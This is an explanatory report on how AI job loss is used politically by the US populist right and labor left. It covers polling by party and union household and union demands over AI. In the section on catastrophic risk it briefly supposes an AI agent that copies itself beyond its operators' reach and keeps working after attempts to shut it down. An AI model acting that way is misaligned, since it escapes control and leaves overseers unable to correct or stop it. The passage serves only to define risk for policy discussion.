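# AI job loss as a political message on the populist right and the labor left

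## What the job-loss argument is and what is disputed about it

The job-loss argument is the claim that artificial intelligence will replace workers faster than the economy creates other jobs for them. In the United States, two political groups that agree on little else have taken it up. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri make the argument to the populist right, conservatives who set ordinary people against corporate and political elites. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont makes it to the labor left, meaning unions and the progressive politicians and groups allied with them. A much smaller group, people who fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, is divided over whether the spread of the job-loss argument helps its cause.

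### The claim and its two audiences

Job displacement is the loss of work because AI does tasks people used to be paid to do, including jobs that employers leave unfilled. A publisher that uses a chatbot to draft its catalog copy and stops hiring junior copywriters has displaced workers, even though it has dismissed no one.

Some of the starkest forecasts of displacement come from inside the AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who believes that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He would also bet against new jobs fully replacing the lost ones. The argument depends mostly on this second claim, because earlier waves of automation also destroyed jobs, but new ones followed. The economist Anton Korinek, whom the Carnegie Endowment also quotes, thinks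 the comparison with the Industrial Revolution fails if companies succeed in building AI that matches people across the board, because it is then possible that labor "becomes optional for the economy."

Forecasts like these can change when people repeat them. In *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports Amodei's warning as applying to half of all white-collar jobs, leaving out the words "entry-level." He also notes that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who has predicted since 2019 that whole classes of jobs will disappear, softened his predictions somewhat in May 2026. Employers have begun to cite AI when they cut labor costs, whether or not it can do the work.

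The usual reply is augmentation, the claim that AI makes workers more productive and does not replace them. For example, a nurse might let an AI system write up her notes and spend the hour she saves with patients. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that whether augmentation protects jobs depends on demand. Employers may hire if customers buy more when a service gets cheaper. But if customers buy the same amount, an employer can produce it with fewer people, so a tool that helps each worker can still lead to some of them losing their jobs. Economists' disagreements about the long run are mostly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can, and whether new kinds of work will appear for people to do.

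Politicians can campaign on AI job loss before economists agree about it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *AI & Jobs* that strategists in both parties see an advantage in the issue. Democrats can tie job losses to the Republican alliance with Silicon Valley, while Republicans can fit the issue into an economic populism that already promises to protect jobs from global and technological change.

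Speakers frame AI job loss differently for the two audiences. Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, which can change how people judge it. A speaker can present the same round of layoffs as necessary for competing with China or as a transfer from workers to shareholders. A podcast by Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, uses the second framing in its title, and its guest, the sociologist Alex Hanna, calls AI "a cudgel against the working class." Populists on the right share the anger at the companies. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Sanders and Bannon both attacked AI billionaires when they appeared at the same Washington event in September 2026.

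Labor and the right are each divided over AI. Mills Rodrigo finds that many unions see reasons to back the AI industry. Right-wing populists share a governing coalition with technology executives and investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

### Why people who fear catastrophe care

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent human disempowerment, through misuse of AI or loss of control. A terrorist group that used an AI model to design and release a pandemic virus would be misusing AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. An AI agent might copy itself to computers beyond its operators' reach and keep working after they try to shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes a slower route, in which people passively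 cede control. This wider definition is more relevant to job loss, because employers who hand work to AI often hand over decisions too.

People who want rules against these dangers, such as compulsory safety tests for the most capable models, have trouble raising the issue's salience, which is how high voters rank it among the problems they consider important. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-country survey in which 57 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, yet respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can worry about AI when a pollster brings it up but seldom think of it otherwise.

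Trippenbach and colleagues want safety campaigners to use the worry about jobs. They argue that elites and institutions settle issues with low salience, and that the technology lobby is strong on AI. Campaigners should therefore raise the salience of AI by talking about harms that people can picture in their own lives, especially to jobs and children, until the public creates "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI's risks. The last step is doubtful because a voter who wants protection from layoffs has no obvious reason to ask for tests of whether a model would resist shutdown. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) takes a more direct approach and treats labor-market effects as part of AI safety itself.

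Leicht drew nearly the opposite lesson in February 2025, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*. He argues that people notice when they or their neighbors lose work, that they vote on it, and that politicians have decades of practice in promising jobs. Once job losses make headlines, he expects them to dominate AI policy, and he expects proposals with no clear connection to them to lose press attention and sponsors in Congress. He saw an early sign at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for AI computing, where reporters repeatedly asked about employment.

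Leicht argues that every response open to safety advocates has a drawback. If they join the workers and industries that AI threatens, they may lose influence with officials who favor AI. Siding with the technology companies would expose them to the backlash against those companies. If they stay neutral, they might find no politician willing to work for rules as demanding as a slowdown.

Critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms before others argued that talk of job loss distracts from extinction. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times in June 2016, in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that worry about an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI, including inequality in the workplace. The charge returned in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published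 a statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. An essay in Noema, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could draw regulators and the public away from surveillance and disinformation. Survey experiments have since tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, but their results are weak evidence on whether talk of jobs draws attention away from extinction.

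### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that the job-loss argument keeps spreading. What happens to concern about catastrophe?

Concern about job loss might raise concern about other AI harms, an effect called carryover. A paralegal who has watched software take over her work, for example, may begin to wonder whether anyone could stop such software if it misbehaved. Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the organizers' case for carryover. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people, says the movement has "to take side roads to get to the destination." On this view, a worker who resents an unaccountable company for replacing her is already close to asking what else that company might build. The organizers base their case on campaigning experience and offer no measurements.

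Leicht instead predicts that concern about job loss will crowd out concern about catastrophe. He also fears, according to Transformer, that a popular movement would take up everyone's complaints and drop extinction, because the demands that draw people to protests, such as a halt to data centers, have little to do with it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups who organize will shape the result. Transformer adds that the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so there is less to lose. That reply does not address another of Leicht's worries, that a badly run popular movement could ruin what he considers the safety community's strongest assets: the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for AI regulation.

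The job-loss message might also leave beliefs about catastrophe unchanged. A voter can see AI, like offshoring, as one more reason employers need fewer people like her. Leicht's own explanation for the power of the jobs issue is that Americans remember what happened to Appalachia and the Rust Belt, so they grasp job loss at once, while loss of control has no such precedent. This suggests the same, since memories of closed factories would not lead people to think about machines that resist shutdown.

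Finally, people might support safety rules without changing their beliefs about catastrophe. Sterri and Skjelbred base a strategy on this possibility in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They expect rapid automation to put many people out of work and to anger unions and the small businesses that stand to lose from it. A coalition of these groups could press governments across the world to ban research on the most advanced AI. Its members would want the ban to protect jobs, and it would "incidentally" protect humanity from extinction.

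The two philosophers, Sterri and Skjelbred, acknowledge problems with their strategy. It needs displacement to come as a sudden shock, because in a slow transition governments can placate workers with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain. It also requires safety advocates to let workers be harmed, which the two call "ethically dubious" at the least. Workers who back a ban to protect their incomes might also stop supporting it if a government offered them enough money, however dangerous the models had become.

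### Voters, movements and legislatures

Each outcome can occur in a voter's beliefs, a movement's demands, or a legislature's agenda. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| Outcome | A voter's beliefs | A movement's demands | A legislature's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | Fear for a job makes the voter more afraid of losing control of AI | A union that campaigns against layoffs adds a demand for limits on systems nobody can shut down | Hearings on layoffs lead members to draft bills on dangerous models |
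| Crowding out | The voter gives catastrophe less thought than before | Organizers drop catastrophe to hold a jobs coalition together | Members spend the session on worker bills and leave safety bills in committee |
| No effect on beliefs about catastrophe | The voter fears for the job and thinks about catastrophe as before | Unions and safety groups go on campaigning apart | Members treat layoffs and dangerous models as unrelated business |
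| Support for safety rules without changed beliefs | The voter backs a testing rule because it might slow automation | A union endorses a safety bill for the sake of jobs | Members add testing rules to a jobs bill to win votes |

Even within one column, the outcomes are easy to confuse. The job-loss argument can leave some voters indifferent to safety rules and lead others to support those rules to protect their jobs, but both groups will give the same answers if a pollster asks only how much they fear catastrophe. The pollster also has to ask about the rules.

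Worry about losing jobs to AI becomes a political demand only if people think politics is the way to address it. In focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Leaders also use their own judgment, so a union whose members fear AI may still support the industry for reasons that a survey of its members would not reveal.

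State bills on AI and labor have been less radical than the number of people who tell pollsters they fear for their jobs would suggest. For *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay for Free Systems, Andy Hall collected the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Most dealt with near-term matters such as child safety and schools, and he judged the labor bills "quite modest and tailored." He also looked at a Fox poll that asked for the country's most important issue and found that at most 1 percent of respondents could have meant AI.

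A voter can fear both unemployment and extinction, and one fear may well increase the other. But a congressional committee has a fixed number of hearing days, so a day spent on severance pay can't be used for testimony on dangerous models. Carryover among voters could therefore coexist with crowding out in Congress. Also, if elites settle issues that the public ranks low, legislators could pass a strict law on advanced models while hardly any voters were thinking about them. We would then learn almost nothing from its passage about whether fear for jobs had changed anyone's mind.

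## Who fears AI job loss, by party and union household

About seven in ten Americans, including most Republicans and most Democrats, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Far fewer expect to lose their own jobs. This difference matters to politicians campaigning on the issue, because voters who think the layoffs will happen to other people may not change their votes over them.

### Fewer jobs in the country

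The most detailed published figures are in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which live interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23, 2026. Seventy percent thought AI would bring "a decrease in the number of job opportunities," 7 percent expected an increase and 18 percent expected not much difference. Sixty-one percent of Republicans, 73 percent of independents and 78 percent of Democrats expected a decrease. Eleven months earlier, 56 percent of all adults had expected one. The 2026 poll has a margin of sampling error of 3.3 points, and the 14-point rise is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

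Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while 5 percent expected more jobs and 14 percent were not sure. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults a similar question in May and found that 65 percent expected a decrease and 18 percent expected an increase. The CBS results have no "not sure" category, so some of the 18 percent may have had no real opinion.

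Polls differ on whether young people are the most pessimistic about AI and jobs. Quinnipiac's youngest group, born between 1997 and 2008, was its most pessimistic, with 81 percent expecting fewer jobs. In the CBS poll, adults under 30 were the least pessimistic age group, at 57 percent, and in Pew's they were level with middle-aged people. Sampling error can't explain a 24-point gap between groups of nearly the same age, and the question wording doesn't obviously explain it either. It would be unwise to base a campaign on the idea that young people are the most afraid.

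Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI job loss, by similar margins in all three polls. The gap was 17 points in the Quinnipiac poll and 18 points in the CBS poll (74 percent against 56). It was 16 points in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an online survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over ten years. Still, at least half of Republicans are worried.

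Republicans are more likely to suspect AI companies' motives than to expect fewer jobs. In the CBS poll, 71 percent of Republicans said the companies encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, while 56 percent expected fewer jobs. Among Democrats, the figures were 83 and 74 percent. A populist speaker who attacks the companies' motives therefore starts with more Republicans in agreement than one who forecasts mass unemployment.

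### Whose job is at risk

Concern about AI's effects on work falls as the questions become more personal. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 memo from Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, includes an online survey of 6,594 people. Seventy-seven percent were concerned that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones could appear, and 79 percent were concerned about young people finding fewer openings. Seventy-two percent were concerned about lower wages "for people like you," and 56 percent were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI in the next year.

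In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, 53 percent feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). The figure was 61 percent among Democrats and 47 percent among Republicans, and it varied little by age, gender or education.

Workers are even less worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac asked the 800 employed people in its sample how concerned they were that AI "may make your job obsolete." Ten percent were very concerned, 20 percent were somewhat concerned, and nearly half were not concerned at all. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose to 30 percent from 21 percent in April 2025.

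Polls of households find more fear of job loss than polls of workers, partly because a household can have more than one worker. If three in ten workers fear for their own jobs, and one partner's fear is unrelated to the other's, then about half of two-earner couples include at least one worried person (the chance that neither worries is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49). A household poll will therefore produce a higher number even if workers are equally worried in both polls. Many households have one earner or none, so this can't be the whole explanation.

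People can expect national job losses and feel safe in their own jobs without contradicting themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, those who predicted a decline would be right, and nine in ten workers would still be right to expect to keep their jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks the gap is less rational, and that people find it easier to predict a tougher market than "to picture themselves on the losing end." The poll can't show which explanation is correct.

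The gap between fearing for jobs in general and fearing for one's own is widest among the youngest. Eighty-one percent of Quinnipiac's youngest group expected fewer jobs, but only 26 percent of the employed people in that group feared losing their own. The second question leaves out anyone still looking for a first job, so if employers respond to AI mostly by not hiring, it misses the people affected first.

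Other polls have the same pattern. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April found that 56 percent thought AI hurts American job creation, while 30 percent thought it hurts their own lives and 43 percent thought it makes no difference to them personally (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

One poll seems to break the pattern. The Center Square (2026), a news service, reported that roughly 70 percent of 2,585 registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs. Many of them must have answered about jobs in general, because only 63 percent of the adults in Quinnipiac's sample had a job. If registered voters work at about the same rate, no more than 63 percent could be worried about their own jobs, even if every worker were.

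Gallup has the longest series on personal fear. Among other worries, it asks workers whether they are worried that "personally, in the near future," their job will become obsolete because of technology. In August 2023, 22 percent of 491 workers were, slightly more than feared a layoff (20 percent) and fewer than feared a cut in benefits (31 percent) (Gallup, 2023). Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported 27 percent, up seven points in a year. The question does not mention AI, so it also counts a warehouse worker who fears robots, but it avoids prompting respondents to think of AI.

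### Party and a worker's own fear

The party gap almost disappears in Quinnipiac's employed sample, where 26 percent of Republicans and 24 percent of Democrats were concerned that AI may make their own jobs obsolete. Independents were the most concerned, at 34 percent. But 56 percent of Republicans were "not concerned at all," compared with 40 percent of Democrats, who more often chose "not so concerned."

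The samples behind those two figures are small. The party figures average out to 30 percent only if about half of the 800 workers were independents or named no party, which leaves roughly 200 from each party. The margin of error on the difference between groups of that size is about 10 points, so the poll is compatible with no gap and also with Democrats being 8 points more fearful.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans were worried that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI. These percentages include people who don't work, about three in ten of the sample. Among people with jobs, the gap was wider, with about 48 percent of Democrats and about 31 percent of Republicans worried.

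Some of the disagreement might come from how the polls treat independents. Annenberg has only 162 independents, so it seems to count people who lean toward a party as members of it. Worried workers who would have told Quinnipiac they were independent may therefore be Democrats in the Annenberg figures. But the largest study of the question, *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), makes this explanation doubtful. It used more than 10,000 answers from Gallup's Workforce Panel in 2024 and 2025. It also assigned independents to the party they had last named, and dropped those who had never named one. Asked how likely their job was "to be eliminated within 5 years due to technology or AI," 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought it somewhat or very likely, a gap that could easily be chance.

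Question wording is a more plausible explanation. Gallup asks workers how likely they are to lose their jobs, while Annenberg asks how they feel about losing their jobs or having their hours cut. Democrats and Republicans may judge the odds much alike but differ in how much the prospect bothers them. However, Quinnipiac also asks about a feeling, and its result is closer to Gallup's, so it is unclear whether wording explains the difference. The share of all workers who told Gallup they were likely to lose their jobs within five years has since risen, from 15 percent in 2025 to 18 percent in February 2026, according to the news site LatestLY (2026).

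### Occupation, education and income

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of blue-collar workers and 71 percent of white-collar workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But 32 percent of white-collar workers feared for their own jobs, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers, 60 percent of whom were not concerned at all. AI use at work may explain the difference, because 49 percent of white-collar workers used AI to do their jobs and only 18 percent of blue-collar workers did.

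That 10-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error, which is about 9 points after accounting for weighting. The blue-collar and white-collar categories also leave out the quarter of employed respondents who called their jobs "something else." For the total to reach 30 percent, roughly 37 percent of these workers must have been worried, more than in either of the other groups. Quinnipiac did not publish their figure or say who they are. They may include shop assistants, carers and call-center staff, who would not obviously choose either label.

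This would help explain why polls of low-paid people find more fear than the blue-collar figure suggests. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) described a January poll from a workforce-skills nonprofit, in which 86 percent said they would take free training. Working Families Power, an organizing group linked to the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters. According to The New Republic, it defined "working-class" by income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether a person had savings to fall back on after a job loss. Seventy-three percent were concerned that AI would cause U.S. job losses, and 62 percent worried about their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them. The second question covers so many people that a figure twice Quinnipiac's is not surprising. The sponsor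 also wants candidates to campaign on the issue, which is a reason to look for the same result in other polls before relying on it.

Bloom and Makridis explain the party gap in using AI, which does not prove the common assumption that Democrats fear AI more because more of them have degrees and desk jobs. Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI at work at least a few times a week. Among workers with similar education, the difference fell to 0.8 points. Among workers who also shared an occupation, an industry and other characteristics, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use it often. The economists found a similar pattern for exposure, an index of how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. Democrats' jobs scored higher, but the difference nearly disappeared among similarly educated people in the same industry.

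They ran no such analysis of fear, and the raw gap of one point left very little to analyze. Their results therefore do not show that education or occupation explains why Democrats are more pessimistic about the country.

A rough calculation suggests that education explains little of that pessimism. Among the workers Bloom and Makridis studied, 57 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans had a college degree. College graduates were 5 points more likely than people without a degree to expect fewer jobs in the Quinnipiac poll, and 7 points more likely among white respondents in the CBS poll. Even using the larger figure, the 27-point difference in degrees would account for less than 2 points (0.27 × 7) of the party gap of 17 or 18. The rest may come from what partisans think of AI in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*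 (September 2026), 53 percent of Democrats considered the risks of AI "very serious," against 29 percent of Republicans. Republicans may also be slower to predict a bad economy while a Republican is president.

Among workers, fear of losing a job to AI differs more by gender than by party or between blue- and white-collar jobs. In Quinnipiac's sample, 39 percent of employed women feared for their own jobs, compared with 23 percent of employed men. Hardly any of the politicians who have taken up the issue frame it in terms of gender.

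### Union households

No published poll seems to report fear of AI job loss among union households, those with at least one union member. Quinnipiac University, CBS News and the Annenberg Public Policy Center all release detailed tables, but none has a column for union members. This is a serious gap because much of the argument about an alliance between unions and the populist right assumes that union families are especially afraid. They might be, if they hear about AI from their unions, but they might also be calmer than other people if they trust a contract to protect them.

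The closest evidence is a poll that David Binder Research conducted for the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, from the labor news outlet People's World, gives the sample as 1,164 registered voters in mid-April 2026, with an oversample of 364 unionists. An oversample includes extra members of one group so that pollsters have enough of them to analyze. Ninety-two percent of everyone surveyed said that society must confront AI's threat to jobs, which leaves little room for union members to differ from voters overall.

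The AFL-CIO press release *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda* reports one result for union households, which see AI about equally as an issue of privacy (net +62) and of freedom (+61). It gives no result for their fear of job loss. The release focuses on trust in unions, which voters trust more than either party or employers.

Could the poll have found a union difference on job fear if one existed? The margin of error can be worked out by hand. For a question that splits people evenly, where uncertainty is greatest, the margin in percentage points is 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents:

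- For the 364 unionists, 98 ÷ √364 gives 5.1 points.
- For the other 800 voters, 98 ÷ √800 gives 3.5 points.
- For the difference between the two groups, the margins combine as √(5.1² + 3.5²), which gives 6.2 points.

If 60 percent of union members and 55 percent of other voters in the poll feared for their jobs, that difference could be due to chance. The gap would have to be more than 6 points to rule that out.

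The true requirement is higher than 6.2 points. The same formula applied to all 1,164 voters gives 2.9 points, exactly the margin that People's World reports, so the published figure does not account for weighting. Pollsters who oversample a group must give each of its members less weight in results for the whole electorate, and they also adjust for age, education and other traits, all of which adds error. Weighting made Quinnipiac's margins about a quarter larger than the simple formula would, and the same increase here would raise 6.2 points to nearly 8. The other 800 voters may also be an ordinary cross-section of the electorate, in which case some of them belong to unions too, and a clean comparison would have to move them to the union group.

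The AFL-CIO emphasizes how little the parties differ on its proposals, with gaps of only 3 to 6 points on transparency, human oversight and a say for workers. Most gaps of that size would be within the margin of error for a poll like this one, so the poll detected little or no party difference. The same test applies to the party gaps in job fear.

| Poll | What people feared or expected | Democrats | Republicans | Gap larger than sampling error? |
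|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Fewer job opportunities | 78% | 61% | Yes |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Fewer jobs in the United States | 74% | 56% | Yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Negative effect on employment over ten years | 66% | 50% | Yes |
| Reuters, June 2026 | Someone in the household out of work | 61% | 47% | Yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Loss of own job or hours (all adults) | 35% | 21% | Yes |
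| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Own job obsolete (workers only) | 24% | 26% | No |
| Bloom and Makridis, 2024–2025 | Own job gone within five years (workers only) | 14% | 13% | No |

### How much the wording matters

The Blue Rose memo has drawn the sharpest criticism of any poll on the subject. Its best-known result comes from a forced choice between two government priorities. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI by funding new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limits tech companies' profits. The other was to give the companies incentives to out-compete the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs." Fifty-eight percent chose helping workers, 20 percent chose the company incentives, and 22 percent were not sure. Among 2024 Trump voters, 50 percent chose helping workers and 24 percent chose the incentives.

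*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the memo. It argued that the choice assumes a conflict between workers and companies, when much economic research finds that productive technology raises living standards over time. People who believe this have no option to pick. ITIF also complained that the memo primes people with talk of a "rigged" economy, and that Blue Rose tested an ad telling viewers that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF says nothing in mainstream economics supports that number. The claim also goes far beyond Amodei's warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

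ITIF is right about the forced choice. Each option pairs a policy with a drawback, and the second option's drawback is lost jobs, so the 58 percent can't be used to estimate how many Americans want to restrain AI companies. The complaint about priming is weaker. Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in a December 2025 survey, separate from the March survey about AI, and offered the opposite view ("mostly fair for everyone") as an alternative. Most of the loaded language is in the slide headings, which respondents presumably never saw.

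A biased question also distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts totals. Harris voters and Trump voters read the same two options, and 67 percent of Harris voters chose the workers, against 50 percent of Trump voters. The slanted wording probably raised both figures, but the gap between them is still some evidence of a difference between the two groups.

Two other results in the memo are better evidence of the effect of wording. When Blue Rose asked people whether they were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, 52 percent were. When it added "because of artificial intelligence," 56 percent were. Taken literally, the second figure should not be higher, since anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. Mentioning AI seems to raise a separate fear, which probably affects every poll that names AI. The memo also has two questions about optimism,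 and their results can support opposite arguments. Asked about "the future development" of AI, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic, which is the result ITIF wanted in the headline. Asked about its long-term impact on society, only 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic.

Concern about jobs also appears in polling other than Blue Rose's. Quinnipiac offered people three outcomes in neutral language, and 70 percent chose fewer jobs. Even ITIF accepts that worries about displacement are real.

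### How much voters care, and the autumn polls

Blue Rose's findings on issue importance offer little support for campaigning on AI alone. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other in a year. Similarly, Hall found that hardly anyone names AI as the country's top problem.

Job loss ranks behind other worries about AI. More voters in the Fox poll thought AI hurts privacy (63 percent) than thought it hurts job creation (56 percent), and the Annenberg center found a similar order. In June 2026, the public affairs firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters to select all their concerns about AI. Fifty-nine percent chose misinformation and scams, 50 percent privacy, 48 percent job losses, and 46 percent humans losing control of powerful AI systems. Fifty percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans chose job losses, again a small gap. Slightly more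 Republicans (50 percent) than Democrats (44 percent) chose loss of control.

By the autumn, fear of AI job loss had grown among workers, as Gallup's seven-point rise shows. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs, so the industry's standard answer, that AI will augment workers, still has to persuade them about jobs.

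In late September the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting American workers, and the same share wanted high priority for keeping AI under human control. Support for each was similar in both parties. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too quickly, by 76 percent to 54 percent. The survey asked about priorities within AI policy, so a person could call one extremely important and never otherwise think about AI policy.

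Neither party yet has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In an April Fox poll, voters favored Democrats over Republicans to handle AI by 51 to 46, within the margin of error. Republicans had a small edge in a September New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

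## How unions define the harm AI does

Besides job loss, unions object to software that monitors or disciplines workers, erodes their skills or copies their faces, and to decisions that no manager will take responsibility for. They pursue these complaints through strikes, contracts and state laws. The contracts are the most precise record of what unions want and how much of it employers will concede.

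### Harm to people who keep their jobs

Union leaders still lead their speeches with job loss. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, told the National Press Club in April 2026 that a big bank expected AI to displace 7 percent of workers over the next few years. People's World reports that she put this at 12 million people, but 7 percent of the 163 million workers she mentioned is 11.4 million.

The AFL-CIO's Workers First Initiative on AI, a written set of principles for employers and legislators launched in October 2025, deals much less with job loss than with how employers use AI on the workers they keep. For workers displaced by AI, it asks for advance notice, income support and retraining. Surveillance systems can alert managers when employees talk in a bathroom or use the word "union." Software can punish people for not smiling enough, or push them to work at an unsafe pace. The federation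 also blames experiments with unproven automation for deskilling, the loss of skill when a machine takes over the parts of a job that need judgment.

Steffens testified to the House Education and Workforce Committee that companies scan employees' emails for signs of union organizing and use key cards and GPS to spot groups of workers gathering to talk. The testimony quotes a school bus driver who told researchers that cameras installed to protect children now point at the drivers, and that managers use the footage in personnel matters. According to People's World, Amazon makes warehouse workers wear badges that record when they leave their stations, even for the restroom, and an algorithm writes dismissal notices for those with too much "time off task."

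A union member in one of the AFL-CIO's focus groups described another harm: a company can answer a complaint with "nobody made that decision. It was the AI." This also matters legally, because American labor law forbids an employer to fire someone for union activity, and proving a violation usually means proving a motive. A manager's emails may reveal a motive, but a program's score may not, even if the program learned to give lower scores to people who organize.

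### Control at work and control over AI

Five of the eight priorities in the Workers First program concern who makes decisions, and in most of those the union wants workers to have more power over management. Two require a person to make or review decisions, so that workers can appeal an automated ruling on pay or discipline and can use their professional judgment to override an AI system. Three would give unions a say before employers, publicly funded researchers or government agencies adopt a system. The remaining priorities deal with copyright, training and civil rights.

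In nearly every case on the AFL-CIO's list, the AI does what the employer wants. People who fear catastrophe have a different problem in mind, which is losing control of AI itself. If a scheduling program cut the hours of anyone who talked about a union, making the program perfectly obedient would not help those workers, because it would already be obeying their boss. A laboratory test proving that the model would never resist being shut down wouldn't help them either.

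Demands for human control of AI at work can sound identical to safety researchers' demands about superintelligence. State Senator Jerry McNerney of California, promoting a bill on automated firing, said in a release from his office that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around." His bill concerns managers and personnel files, while a separate California law addresses catastrophic harm by requiring safety protocols for the largest models, according to a news story on his office's website.

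Union demands partly overlap with concerns about losing control of AI. A hospital that lets nurses overrule a faulty alarm keeps them in the habit of overruling machines and leaves the decision with people. The AFL-CIO also wants companies to test AI systems before and during use, and to be liable when the systems harm the public. But its principles never mention AI that escapes human control, and they include no limit on building more capable models.

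Unions do work with people who want such limits. The AFL-CIO, several large unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that also campaigns on the dangers of advanced models, signed a joint statement on federal AI rules, which the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) published. They agreed that a weak federal framework would quickly go out of date. Because the agreement is about who may regulate AI, groups can sign it whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

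### Strikes in Hollywood and on the docks

Film and television writers struck from May to September 2023, and actors from July to November. Both unions had other demands, mainly over streaming pay, but a deadlock over AI helped cause the actors' strike, and AI was among the last issues settled. Neither union won a ban on AI. Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* describes the writers' deal as allowing the use of AI as a writing tool and protecting against scripts generated entirely by AI.

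The actors won a right of consent over digital replicas, which are computer copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, explains that the employer legally owns a replica made from an actor's work on a film but can't use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The union got much less on performers that AI invents from scratch. A studio that wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain over it.

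When the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck at East and Gulf Coast ports in October 2024, its existing contract already required union permission for automation. The Hill's *Automation takes center stage in port negotiations* reported that the union's president, Harold Daggett, wanted to go further, with "airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation." The ILA says employers promised in the early 2000s that a new terminal with semi-automated cranes would create thousands of jobs, and that this terminal became the model for automation that now threatens jobs at other ports.

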